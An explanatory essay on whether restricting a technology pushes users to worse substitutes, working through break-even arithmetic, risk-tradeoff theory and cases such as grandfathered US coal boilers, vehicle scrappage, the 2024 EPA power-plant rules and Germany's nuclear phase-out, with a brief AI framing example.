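# When Restricting a Technology Pushes People to Worse Substitutes: Evidence and Implications for AI

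## The claim and how to test it

Governments and companies can restrict a technology by banning it, licensing it, capping its use, refusing certain customers or requiring a safer design. Opponents of a restriction often argue that users will switch to a substitute, usually something older, cruder or harder to control, and that total harm will rise. Versions of this argument appear in disputes over air pollution, nuclear power, nicotine, opioids, weapons, driverless cars and artificial intelligence (AI). Economists and lawyers have studied such side effects since at least the 1970s, mostly in the regulation of health and environmental risks.

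A small recent case fits the pattern. In March 2026 the US State Department, under a presidential order to drop Anthropic's AI products, switched its internal chatbot from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, an older model from its rival OpenAI. The chatbot's data had run to June 2025 but stopped at May 2024 after the switch, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. The older data alone does not establish that the switch harmed anyone.

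### What people do after a restriction

A restriction is any ban, licence, limit, refusal or design change that makes a technology harder to get or use. People who lose access can go without, fall back on an older technology that the rule leaves alone (a legacy substitute), move to a newer product that the rule does not yet cover, or get the same thing illicitly. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman 1988) recounts the textbook example of illicit supply, in which a price cap on bread sends some of it to the black market and the average price may end up higher than before.

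People respond to most restrictions in several of these ways at once, and some responses are easier to see than others. Ordinary statistics include sales of legal substitutes but miss most illicit use. People who quit leave hardly any trace, so they are easy to overlook in arguments about who switched to what.

Older substitutes aren't always worse, either. The United States banned cyclamates, a family of artificial sweeteners, as a cancer risk, and consumers turned to saccharin, an older sweetener that tests had also linked to cancer. Canada banned saccharin and allowed cyclamates. In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, Peter Huber (1983) observed that one of the two countries had banned the safer product, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no legal power to find out whether it was the United States. Huber still believed that new technologies are "almost uniformly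 safer than the old ones they replace". That may well be true of the new products that succeed in the market, but regulators restrict the ones that look dangerous, so we can infer little about any particular ban from the average.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a restriction prevents *N* units of use, each of which would have done harm *h*. A share *d* of that use, the diversion share, moves to a substitute that does harm *H* per unit. The restriction takes away *Nh* of harm and adds *NdH*, which gives:

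change in total harm = *N*(*dH* − *h*)

Harm therefore rises only if *d* is greater than *h*/*H*. This ratio is the break-even share. *N* has dropped out of the condition: it affects how much harm changes, and has no bearing on the direction. If the substitute is no more harmful than the restricted thing, *h*/*H* is at least 1, and since *d* cannot exceed 1, no amount of switching makes matters worse. (The units have to match. If people need two of the substitute to replace one of the original, *H* is the harm of both.)

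If 100 units of use cause 1 unit of harm each and the substitute is five times as harmful, the break-even share is 0.2. At *d* = 0.1, ten units move to the substitute and cause 50 units of harm, so total harm falls by half. At *d* = 0.3, thirty units move and cause 150 units of harm, so total harm rises by half even though the other seventy units of use disappear.

With several substitutes, the test compares *h* with the sum of each share times its harm. Suppose 60 of the 100 units vanish, 30 go to a substitute half as harmful as the original, and 10 go to one five times as harmful. Total harm falls from 100 to 65, with 15 from the milder substitute and 50 from the worse one. A quarter of the units that switched account for more than three quarters of the remaining harm, which is a reason to examine very harmful substitutes first, even if few people switch to them.

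The diversion share divided by the break-even share is the fraction of the benefit that switching cancels. A result below 1 is leakage, meaning the restriction achieves less than its supporters hoped but total harm still falls, while a result above 1 is a backfire. Critics of a rule often show only leakage but claim a backfire. For example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers respond to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and people cite this "Peltzman effect" as proof that safety rules increase deaths. But as Sunstein (2022) points out in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, Peltzman found that the danger offset the gain, which is complete leakage rather than a backfire.

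The formula leaves out two things that can change whether a restriction is worthwhile. One is the benefit people got from the restricted thing. Suppose each unit of use, original or substitute, was worth 0.6 to the user on the same scale as the harm. At *d* = 0.1, the restriction cuts harm by 50 but also cuts total use by 90 units, which were worth 54, so society ends up slightly worse off even though harm has halved. Because harm fell, this isn't a backfire, and an opponent of the rule would do better to argue from what people gave up than from what they switched to.

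The other omission is a small chance of catastrophe. Give each unit of the restricted thing a one-in-ten-million chance of a disaster that does 10 million of harm. Expected harm per unit goes from 1 to 2, the break-even share doubles to 0.4, and the diversion share of 0.3 that sank the restriction above now leaves it a success, with expected harm down from 200 to 150. If the chance is one in a million, expected harm is 11 per unit, the break-even share is 2.2, and a backfire is impossible at any level of switching. Hardly anyone could tell those two probabilities apart from experience. Where one side fears a catastrophe, then, good data on switching may settle nothing, because the answer hangs on a number that neither side can measure. (A substitute with a disaster risk of its own raises *H* in the same way and pushes the break-even share back down.)

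### Old risks, new risks

Why would a regulator ever restrict the less harmful of two products? Huber, at the time a law clerk at the US Supreme Court with a doctorate in mechanical engineering, gave an answer that later writers kept returning to. American agencies deal with old hazards by setting standards: a business carries on until the agency shows that it is causing significant harm. They deal with new hazards by screening: a business must ask permission first and prove that its product is safe. Cars get standards and aircraft get screening; the same goes for coal and new nuclear plants. Ignorance thus counts in favour of the old product and against the new one. (Grandfathering, the exemption of what already exists from a rule that binds what is new, is the bluntest version.)

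Testing costs add to the bias against new products. Huber noted that a pesticide maker might have to spend $20 million on tests for a licence, so a perfectly safe pesticide that would earn $19 million never reaches the agency. Regulation is more lenient with old hazards. The Supreme Court approved a cotton-dust standard on the ground that anything stricter would cost the industry too much, although the workplace safety agency estimated that 15% of textile workers would still have byssinosis, a lung disease. Huber attributes this double standard to politics, since people notice when a familiar product disappears, but those who would have gained from a new one never learn what they missed.

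Huber concluded that a ban may raise or lower total risk and that the outcome "depends entirely on what is left behind". This is the break-even test without the diversion share. That share matters in Huber's best example, the FDA's ban on soft-drink bottles made of acrylonitrile, a plastic that leached small amounts of a carcinogen. The old alternative was glass, and exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year. Whether the ban backfired depends on how many bottlers went back to glass. Huber gave no figure, but joked in the same passage that plastic bottles had been a great setback for trial lawyers, which implies that other plastics reached the shops anyway.

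Huber wanted a single agency to regulate all the products that compete for the same use, and to compare their risks directly. Critics replied that risks don't share a scale, because the public fears cancer more than cuts and a rare disaster differs in kind from regular small accidents. Huber answered that an agency that refuses to compare risks will be paralysed, which blocks new risks but leaves old ones in place. This seems right about agencies, but it doesn't supply a common scale, and *h*/*H* can't be calculated without one.

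The fullest treatment came in 1995 from John Graham and Jonathan Wiener at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. Graham and Wiener, in *Risk versus Risk*, collected case studies of health and environmental measures that created new dangers, among them bans on chemicals that brought in riskier replacements. They called the danger that a measure aims at the target risk, and any danger that the measure itself brings about a countervailing risk. They then sorted the results by whether the new harm was of the same kind and fell on the same people:

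| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| Different people | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

Replacing one suspect sweetener with another is a risk offset, while replacing a carcinogenic bottle with an explosive one is a risk substitution. Removing asbestos from a school can be a risk transfer, because the removal crew breathes in the fibres. The bottom row matters when adding up harms, because the total can fall even though a particular group of people ends up worse off.

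Environmentalists did not welcome this. Esty wrote in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of the book, that risk had become "a four-letter word" among them. But a federal appeals court was more receptive, and faulted the US highway safety agency for setting a fuel-economy standard without properly considering that it might make large cars more expensive and so leave more people in older or smaller cars that were less protective in a crash. In 2001 Graham became head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

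In 2002 the legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz objected, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, that the method looked for regulations' harmful side effects but not their unplanned benefits. For example, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, meant to clean the air, also cut deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. To account for such benefits, *h* in the formula has to include every harm that the restricted thing does, not just the one that prompted the rule. If each unit of use also causes 0.5 units of some unnoticed harm, the break-even share in the running example rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the restriction at *d* = 0.3 breaks even instead of backfiring.

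### The perversity thesis

Anyone can assert substitution without measuring it, and opponents of reform have long done so. Hirschman's 1988 lecture, which grew into the 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, traced the habit from the French Revolution to the modern welfare state and sorted the standard objections into three types. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will achieve the opposite of its aim, the futility thesis that it will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis that it will endanger some earlier gain. In the terms used above, perversity is backfire and futility is complete leakage.

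Hirschman accepted that perverse effects happen, but argued that they are much rarer than the people who invoke them suppose. Typically "some positive margin survives". Seatbelts, for example, may make a few drivers careless, but total deaths are unlikely to go up. Policymakers also learn from experience and can correct a rule that goes wrong. Hirschman had once checked a case himself, a 1936 land reform in Colombia meant to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts held that it had led landlords to evict their tenants, but when Hirschman went through the historical record, he found that the law had a variety of useful results.

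This is a good reason for suspicion but not for dismissal. Hirschman did not count cases either, and the claim about a surviving margin rests mostly on plausibility, like the claims he was answering. The point about learning applies best to rules that officials revisit every few years, and less well to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as demolishing a power station.

Looking back after thirty years, Sunstein found that perversity claims are often "evidence-free speculations" and proposed testing them. Some are specific enough to test. For example, the legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued that automatic enrolment in American retirement plans can reduce total saving, because the plans sign up more workers but at a default contribution of 3% of pay, which is less than many would have chosen for themselves. Researchers can check that claim against payroll records. They can't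 test a prediction that people will simply find a way round a rule, because it doesn't specify which substitute people will use or what share of them will switch.

### What would have happened anyway

Testing the claim requires estimating what would have happened without the restriction, since nobody can observe it. Comparing use of the substitute before and after a ban is a poor way to estimate this, because use may already have been rising.

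The usual tool is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a place under a restriction with the change in a place without it. Columbia Public Health's *Difference-in-Difference Estimation* notes that John Snow, the English physician who traced cholera to drinking water, used the same logic in the 1850s. Suppose a province bans a product, which prevents 40 units of use per 1,000 people, while use of a substitute five times as harmful rises from 20 to 30 units per 1,000. A before-and-after comparison gives a diversion share of 10 out of 40, or 0.25, which would mean the ban backfired. But in a neighboring province without the ban, use of the substitute rose from 18 to 24, so six of the ten extra units would probably have come anyway. Diversion is then 4 out of 40, or 0.1, which would mean the ban halved the harm those 40 units would have done.

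This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the ban, outcomes in the two provinces would have changed by the same amount. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption "fundamentally untestable", because no one can observe what would have happened without the ban in the province that had it. Researchers usually check whether the trends were parallel before the ban, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove that they would have stayed parallel.

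Wang and colleagues use an example from American labour economics to show how misleading this kind of comparison can be. They compared 584 counties in states that raised their minimum wage in 2007 with 1,377 counties in states that had not. Teenage employment was 2.77% lower in the first group. But the same comparison for 2006, before the increase, showed it 3.9% lower, when a valid comparison would have found no difference. Adjusting for differences in population, education, poverty and region widened the 2007 gap to 3.66% and barely changed the 2006 gap, which was then 3.8%. If the 2006 gap carried over into 2007, it accounts for the entire apparent effect of the higher wage.

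Substitution creates additional measurement problems. People under a ban may buy the product in a neighboring area, which raises sales there and distorts the result if that area is the comparison. A worldwide treaty leaves no unaffected place to compare. Illicit use is largely unrecorded, so estimates of diversion that rely on sales data will tend to be too low. Switching also takes time, so a study that ends after one year may miss suppliers who enter the market in the third.

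### AI terms

An AI model is a program that computes its output using a large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whereas a company that keeps its model's parameters private can cut users off. Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block certain requests. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Developers and regulators often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute governance means controlling AI through the chips and data centres it needs.

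## Pollution rules that exempted old power plants and cars

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission limits for new power plants and left existing ones to the states. Coal plants released most of the country's sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A large coal boiler whose construction began after 1971 could emit at most 1.2 pounds of the gas per million British thermal units of heat. Owners could meet this limit by burning low-sulphur coal.

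In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit programme for new and substantially modified plants. Large new boilers now also had to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise have released. Burning low-sulphur coal was no longer enough, so in practice owners had to install scrubbers, which strip the gas from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost for a 100-megawatt boiler at $25 million to $150 million up front and $0.8 million to $2 million a year after that. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners modified them in a way that raised emissions.

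Congress expected this grandfathering to matter for only a few decades, because boilers usually lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would be gone within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

### Why old boilers stay open

Suppose an old boiler costs $20 million a year to run, and a more efficient new one would cost $19 million, including repayments on its construction. The owner would replace the old boiler. But if only new boilers must have scrubbers, and a scrubber adds $3 million a year, the owner keeps the old one until its running costs pass $22 million, which may take many years. The exemption also makes the old boiler cheaper to run per hour than competing boilers with scrubbers, so it runs more often.

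Owners will spend heavily to keep this advantage. By the late 1980s, some of the utility Duke Energy's exempt plants were often or always out of service. A company would normally scrap such plants, but from 1988 to 2000 Duke replaced and redesigned boiler parts, at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit, according to court documents that Bialek and colleagues cite.

The panelists in *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016) disagreed about whether Congress had a choice in exempting old plants. Richard Revesz, the co-author of *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, called the exemption the "tragic flaw" of the Act. William Bumpers, a lawyer who represented owners of old coal plants, answered that forcing every major polluter to install controls at once would have been politically impossible in 1970. He said it would also have been wasteful, because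 many plants weren't pushing local air pollution above legal limits. Bumpers also pointed out that existing plants were never free of all limits, since the Act set air quality standards for each area and states were supposed to impose whatever controls on plants were needed to meet them.

Jack Lienke, who wrote a book on the subject with Revesz, replied that the states had often failed to do this. Courts gave plants that missed deadlines more time. Some plants met the local standard by building taller chimneys, which cleaned the air nearby but sent the pollution to other states (a risk transfer, in Graham and Wiener's terms). In 2010 about 40% of Americans still lived in areas that failed at least one standard. The Clean Water Act, which Congress passed in 1972, imposed controls on existing polluters, though weaker ones than on new polluters. So Congress could probably have passed some limit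 on old power plants in 1970, though perhaps not one as strict as the limit on new plants.

### What the exemption did

Bialek and colleagues, including Revesz, tried to measure the effect of the exemption. They followed 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017, 542 of which closed in that period, and compared exempt boilers with those subject to New Source Review. Exempt boilers ran less and closed more often because they were older and smaller, so a simple comparison would get the direction of the effect wrong. The researchers therefore adjusted for age, size, type of owner, fuel prices, local demand and other sulphur rules, including a set of state limits compiled from old state codes. They also classed each boiler by its original status, because owners who later gave up the exemption were probably unusual.

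The 2022 version of the study estimated that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of closing in any given year by 1.5 percentage points and added about 800 hours of running time a year. The published version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), raised these estimates to 2.4 points (a 60% reduction) and about 1,150 hours. This implies that roughly 4% of boilers would have closed each year without the exemption. At constant rates, half of a group of boilers would close within 17 years without the exemption and within 43 years with it.

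The estimate of the damage, by contrast, fell from up to $65 billion a year in 2022 to up to $2.5 billion in 2025. The larger figure was for 1998, the worst year, when exempt boilers emitted an estimated 1.5 million tons more sulphur dioxide than they would have under New Source Review. That is about $43,000 of harm per ton. After a 26-fold revision, the dollar estimate looks much less certain than the effect on closures and running time.

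Not all of this damage comes from substitution. Let *B* be the number of exempt boilers, *T* the hours each one runs, *e* its emissions per hour and *s* the emissions per hour of a boiler subject to New Source Review. If Δ marks the change that the exemption causes, then approximately:

extra emissions = (*B*Δ*T* + *T*Δ*B*)(*e* − *s*) + *BT*Δ*e*

The first part covers longer hours and later closures, which add pollution only to the extent that exempt boilers are dirtier than the ones they displace. The second part covers the hours that old boilers would have run anyway, but with cleaner exhaust if the rule had applied to them. This second part involves no switching, and it may well be large, since Bialek and colleagues reported in slides from 2023 that the exemption had roughly doubled emissions per hour.

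Almost all the exempt boilers are older than almost all the others, so differences in technology could be mistaken for effects of the rule, and no adjustment fully removes this problem. Bialek and colleagues argue that the age gap makes their estimates too low, because newer boilers are more efficient and should have run more and lasted longer without the rule. When they kept only boilers that started up between 1972 and 1994, the effects were in the same direction but smaller. The effect on running hours also faded after about 2010, as gas became cheap and new rules approached.

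Plant owners complained about the rule that ended a plant's exemption if its owner made a major modification. Nobody agreed where routine maintenance ended and major modification began. In 1999 the federal government sued seven utility companies and the Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. Utilities warned that this would deter useful upgrades. Detroit Edison, for instance, wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a more efficient design. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that this would count as a major modification, and the company eventually agreed to hold the plant's output at its earlier level.

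Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, checked whether such cases were typical. They compared plants at risk of losing the exemption with plants that had little to lose because they already had scrubbers. When the threat of enforcement grew in the late 1990s, the plants at risk cut capital spending by more, but their maintenance spending changed little and their fuel efficiency got no worse. The later version, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, reports no discernible effect on emissions either. This is evidence against the utilities' warnings, but it doesn't contradict Bialek and colleagues, who measured the effect of having the exemption rather than the threat of losing it.

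Bushnell and Wolfram's evidence on closures was more mixed. Plants in strictly regulated areas were more likely to close than others, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But plants in strict areas were much less likely to close if the surrounding areas were also strict, which would have made a replacement expensive to build anywhere nearby. Bushnell and Wolfram called this suggestive evidence that the exemption had kept plants open longer.

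The Act as a whole may even have shifted electricity generation away from old plants. In counties that failed the air standards, state and local regulators pressed existing plants to clean up. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* (Clay, Jha and colleagues, 2021) found that this lowered productivity by 16%, with the losses concentrated in plants built before 1963. Output then moved from older plants to plants opened after 1972, which offset about half of the total loss. The law therefore favoured old plants in one part and penalised them in another, so studying either part alone reveals little about its overall effect on them.

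### Old cars

The economist Howard Gruenspecht described the same problem with cars in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982). Stricter exhaust standards make new cars more expensive, so some buyers choose a used car instead. This raises used-car prices and makes more old cars worth repairing. For example, an owner would scrap a car that needs a $900 repair if it would be worth only $800 afterwards, but would pay for the repair if the new standards had raised that value to $1,000. A car built before the standards then stays on the road. Gruenspecht's simulations of the stricter 1981 standards suggested that total emissions could rise for the first few years. Economists now call this delay in scrapping the Gruenspecht effect.

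Fuel-economy standards can have the same effect. Bushnell and Wolfram cite Goldberg (1998), which found some evidence that American fuel-economy standards increased sales of used vehicles. But sales figures don't measure how much fuel the older cars burn or how much longer they last.

Jacobsen and van Benthem estimated those missing numbers in their 2015 paper, *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*. They used changes in the price of petrol, which affect a used car's value without affecting its condition. When petrol becomes more expensive, efficient used cars gain value relative to inefficient ones, so fewer efficient cars and more inefficient ones should be scrapped. They found that a $1 change in the price of a gallon changed the number of efficient cars scrapped relative to inefficient ones by 18%. From this and similar comparisons, they estimated that a 10% rise in a used car's value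 reduces scrapping by about 7%. In a model of fuel-economy standards, this reduction in scrapping cancelled 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings.

Exhaust standards did much better than Gruenspecht's early simulations might suggest. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2023), Jacobsen, Sallee, Shapiro and van Benthem found that air pollutant emissions per mile from new American vehicles had fallen by more than 99% since standards began in 1967, mostly because of the standards. Regulators achieved this without taxing the pollution from old cars, which now produce most of the remaining emissions. According to the study, raising registration fees on dirty vehicles would bring larger gains than tightening standards for new ones.

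Lifespan partly explains the difference between cars and boilers. Few cars last as long as a coal boiler, so even if owners keep their old cars a little longer, cars built under the new standard soon make up most of the fleet. Congress counted on boilers being replaced in the same way, but they stayed in use for decades.

### Leakage or backfire?

None of this historical evidence shows a lasting backfire, and the fuel-economy result is clearly leakage. Bialek and colleagues find that the exemption did great harm, but they compare the actual programme with one that covers every boiler. The programme could still have done good overall. Showing a backfire would require comparing the programme with no programme at all.

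That comparison requires a small change to the break-even test, because this kind of rule deters companies from building some new boilers but also makes the ones they still build cleaner. Suppose a new boiler emits 100 units without the rule and 10 with it, while an old boiler emits 150. If the rule leads owners to keep the old boiler in a fraction *d* of planned replacements, average emissions are 10 + 140*d*. This exceeds 100 only if *d* is above 0.64, so the rule would have to prevent nearly two thirds of planned replacements to raise emissions.

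Now suppose an earlier rule had already cut new boilers' emissions to 40 units, and a stricter one cuts them to 10. The break-even share falls to 30 ÷ 140, or 0.21. The second rule removes less pollution from each new boiler, but does just as much harm each time it keeps an old one open. So rules that exempt old equipment should be more likely to backfire each time regulators tighten them. This fits Gruenspecht's case, in which regulators were tightening limits that were already fairly strict.

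Other studies of the period suggest that the harm was limited. Bushnell and Wolfram report that Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied electric utilities from 1969 to 1983 and found that stricter rules for new plants raised the age of the equipment in use but had no significant effect on overall emissions. Levinson (1999) found no significant effect even on the age of facilities in commercial printing and paint manufacturing. Scrubbers are unusually expensive, so coal boilers are probably close to a worst case for exempting old equipment.

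### Covering old and new alike

The economist Robert Stavins, writing in Grist, argued for a cap on total pollution with tradable permits, so that owners of old and new plants face the same cost for each ton. Congress had done this for sulphur dioxide in 1990 with the Acid Rain Program, which required plant owners to hold a permit for every ton their plants emitted. The owner of an old boiler without a scrubber then had to pay for its extra pollution, either by buying permits or by using permits they could have sold.

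The programme did include a kind of grandfathering, giving owners of old plants free permits based on their fuel use between 1985 and 1987. But owners kept receiving the permits after a plant closed, as Bialek and colleagues note, so they didn't need to keep it open to collect them. A government can compensate the owners of old equipment without rewarding them for continuing to use it.

Regulators later wrote rules aimed directly at existing plants. One limited pollution that crossed state lines, and another limited mercury and other toxic emissions. Bumpers estimated that complying with the mercury rule could require a $500 million scrubber at a 600-megawatt plant, an expense that was hard to justify at most old plants when gas was so cheap. Many coal plants did close, but Linn and McCormack (2017) modelled the decline and attributed nearly all of it to low gas prices and weak electricity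 demand. Rules on nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants, explained most of the two-thirds fall in those emissions but had little effect on whether plants closed.

Governments have tried paying owners to scrap old cars. The federal "Cash for Clunkers" programme of 2009 gave buyers up to $4,500 for trading in an old car for a more efficient new one. Mian and Sufi (2012) compared cities with many eligible cards to cities with few, and found that the programme mostly brought forward purchases that people would have made within a few months anyway. Such a payment prevents only the pollution that the old car would have emitted in its remaining life, which may be short. An annual fee on dirty cars lowers their value every year, which directly counteracts the Gruenspecht effect.

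### The 2024 power-plant rules

In 2024 the EPA set limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Coal plants due to run beyond 2038 had to capture their carbon from 2032, and those due to close between 2032 and 2038 had to burn at least 40% gas from 2030. New gas plants that ran at more than 40% of capacity also had to capture their carbon from 2032, but existing gas plants did not.

Luo and Jenkins (2025), in *US EPA’s power plant rules reduce CO2 emissions*, put these limits into a model that picks the cheapest mix of power plants to meet American demand up to 2040. They ran each rule separately and then in combination:

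| Rules in force | Change in total CO2 emissions, 2023–2040, compared with no rules |
|---|---|
| New gas plants only | +4% |
| Coal plants only | −12% |
| Coal and new gas plants (the 2024 rules) | −14% |
| Coal plants, plus all gas plants that run more than 20% of the time | −32% |

On its own, the rule for new gas plants backfires. It makes them more expensive to run, so generation shifts to coal, existing nuclear plants and renewables. Emissions from gas fall by 23% in 2040, but the extra emissions from coal outweigh this, for a net increase of 870 million tons of carbon dioxide by then. Once coal plants have limits of their own, the same rule reduces emissions, because generation can't shift to coal as easily.

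Even then, leakage among the gas plants is large. In the model, nearly all the efficient new gas plants without carbon capture run at exactly 40% of capacity, just low enough to avoid the requirement, while older gas plants generate almost twice as much as under the coal rule alone. The extra reductions from the new-gas rule cost $75 a ton, against an average of $17 for the whole package.

Regulating only the old plants would be no better. When Luo and Jenkins required carbon capture at every existing gas plant but exempted lightly used new ones, companies in the model closed most of the old plants and built many new ones to run part-time. Emissions were barely lower than under the 2024 rules, and the average cost per ton roughly doubled. Applying the same standard to old and new plants worked. A national cap would have achieved the same reduction as the 2024 rules for $3 a ton, but the Supreme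 Court had ruled in 2022 that the EPA lacked the authority to set a limit for the whole sector.

These results come from a model and depend heavily on the price of gas. Across the cases Luo and Jenkins modeled, the 2024 rules cut emissions in 2040 by 18% to 58%. The model also assumed that the 2022 clean-energy tax credits would continue, but Congress scaled back many of them in 2025.

The rules did not last long enough for anyone to test the predictions. On September 14, 2026, the agency repealed the limits on existing coal plants and the carbon-capture requirement for new gas plants, and proposed to remove all its remaining greenhouse-gas standards for the sector. EPA (2026) estimates the repeal will save up to $310 billion. Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards* estimates the climate and health damage at four to eight times the savings in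 compliance costs, with coal plants staying open longer. *EPA Emissions Repeal Reshapes Power Rules* (Jones, 2026) reports that states and cities are challenging the repeal in court.

The leakage that Luo and Jenkins found was a reason to extend the rules to old gas plants, or at most to drop the rule on new ones. The EPA also repealed the coal rule, which alone produces 12 of the 14 percentage points of reduction in their model.

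## Germany's nuclear phase-out and coal

Germany closed its nuclear reactors because the public feared a rare catastrophe, and it had plenty of coal plants that could replace them. Demand for electricity hardly changes in the short run, so other plants have to replace nearly all of a closed reactor's output, and the diversion share is close to 1. Whether a closure backfires therefore depends almost entirely on whether the replacement does more harm than the reactor would have, including the risk of an accident.

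Germany began its nuclear exit before the Fukushima accident. On June 11, 2001, Gerhard Schröder's government agreed with the reactor operators to phase out nuclear power (Money.pl, *Niemcy popełniły błąd*, 2026). Each reactor could produce a set amount of additional electricity before closing, and only two had closed by 2010. Late that year, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the remaining 17, which supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. In March 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, Merkel ordered eight reactors offline.

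That closure became permanent in August 2011. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, lists single reactor closures in 2015, 2017 and 2019, and three more at the end of 2021. The last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022, but Germany kept them running until April 15, 2023 because of the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### What replaced the reactors

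Power companies generally use the plants with the lowest running costs first, then add more expensive ones until supply meets demand. Reactors are cheap to run once built. When one closes, more expensive plants replace its output, and in Germany many of those burned coal.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, used a model to estimate the size of this shift. They trained an algorithm on data from German power plants from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). They then ran it once with the closures and once with the reactors still operating, and took the difference as the estimated effect of the exit. Since both runs are predictions, errors common to both should mostly cancel out. A weakness is that only about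 the first 14 months of data cover the grid before the 2011 closures.

Coal plants and net electricity imports filled most of the gap. The researchers used the extra fuel burned to estimate the added air pollution, the deaths it caused and the monetary value of those deaths. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by local air pollution. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at $12 billion and the deaths at about 1,100 a year. The lower published cost implies either fewer deaths or a lower value per death, so 1,100 is probably a high estimate.

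In 2025, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues reassessed the exit for WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, and the Anthropocene Institute. They used a simpler method, assuming that without the exit the reactors would have produced as much every year as in 2010, which gives 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) of lost output by the end of 2023. They also assumed that coal replaced 98% of this output and gas the rest. On these assumptions, they estimated that the exit caused 730 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide and 19,200 early deaths, or 24 per TWh of lost output.

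At that rate, deaths from 2012 to 2017 come to about 1,100 a year, the same as in the 2019 working paper. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the campaign group's estimate doesn't allow for the imports that Jarvis and colleagues found. The carbon figure may also overstate the climate damage. The European Union caps total carbon emissions from power plants, so when German plants use more permits, emissions elsewhere can fall. The cap doesn't cover the pollutants that cause most of the deaths.

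### Would coal have fallen faster?

Defenders of the exit can argue that renewables more than replaced the lost nuclear output. Between 2010 and 2019, Germany's annual nuclear output fell by 62 TWh, while renewable output grew from about 105 TWh to about 240 TWh and coal output fell by about a third.

But this is a before-and-after comparison. If Germany had built the same wind and solar farms and kept its reactors, it could have burned even less coal or exported more electricity. A better defence of the phase-out is that Germany wouldn't have built as many wind and solar farms without it. The government that negotiated the phase-out presented it as part of a move to renewables, and voters who disliked nuclear power may have accepted renewable subsidies for that reason. But to offset all the nuclear output lost in 2019, the phase-out would have to account for 62 of the 135 TWh of growth in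 renewables, nearly half. That seems too much, since the subsidies were already in place in 2000 and growth was well under way by 2011. Deschenes reports that coal and imports remained the main replacements even after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables, and that the effect lasted through 2019.

The harm attributed to the 2011 decision also depends on the baseline. Under the 2001 agreement, the reactors would have closed anyway as their quotas ran out. If that agreement is the baseline, the 2011 decision only closed them sooner and is responsible for much less of the harm in later years.

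Italy gave up its nuclear reactors after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, but RenewEconomy's *Why Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics* cites it as a large industrial economy that has never used nuclear power. Even if that were true, a country managing without nuclear power would be weak evidence about the cost of closing reactors that already work.

Much of the dispute is about the order in which Germany closed its nuclear and coal plants. Sigmar Gabriel, the minister in charge of the energy transition, wrote to Sweden's prime minister in 2014 that Germany could not give up nuclear power and coal at the same time. If he was right, closing reactors early kept coal plants running longer. Germany later passed a law to end coal power by 2038.

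### Tennessee and Japan

An earlier American case shows the switch to coal more directly. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected reactors more strictly. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large government-owned utility, shut all five of its operating reactors, at the Browns Ferry and Sequoyah plants, which had been producing about 1,800 gigawatt-hours a month. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) compared the 18 months before and after the shutdown and found that coal replaced the lost output roughly one for one. The Paradise coal plant in Kentucky made up about a quarter of the lost output.

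Because the extra output was unevenly spread, Severnini could use difference-in-differences to compare births near the coal plants that ran more with births near those whose output hardly changed. Near the Paradise plant, average birth weight fell by about 134 grams, from around 3,270, and pregnancies were about half a week shorter. In Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*, the epidemiologist Beate Ritz likened the effect to that of a pregnant woman smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. Airborne particles near Paradise had risen from the 40s to the 50s of micrograms per cubic metre, still well under the legal limit of 75. Near the Cumberland plant, where particles rose by a similar amount from a lower level, Severnini found no significant effect.

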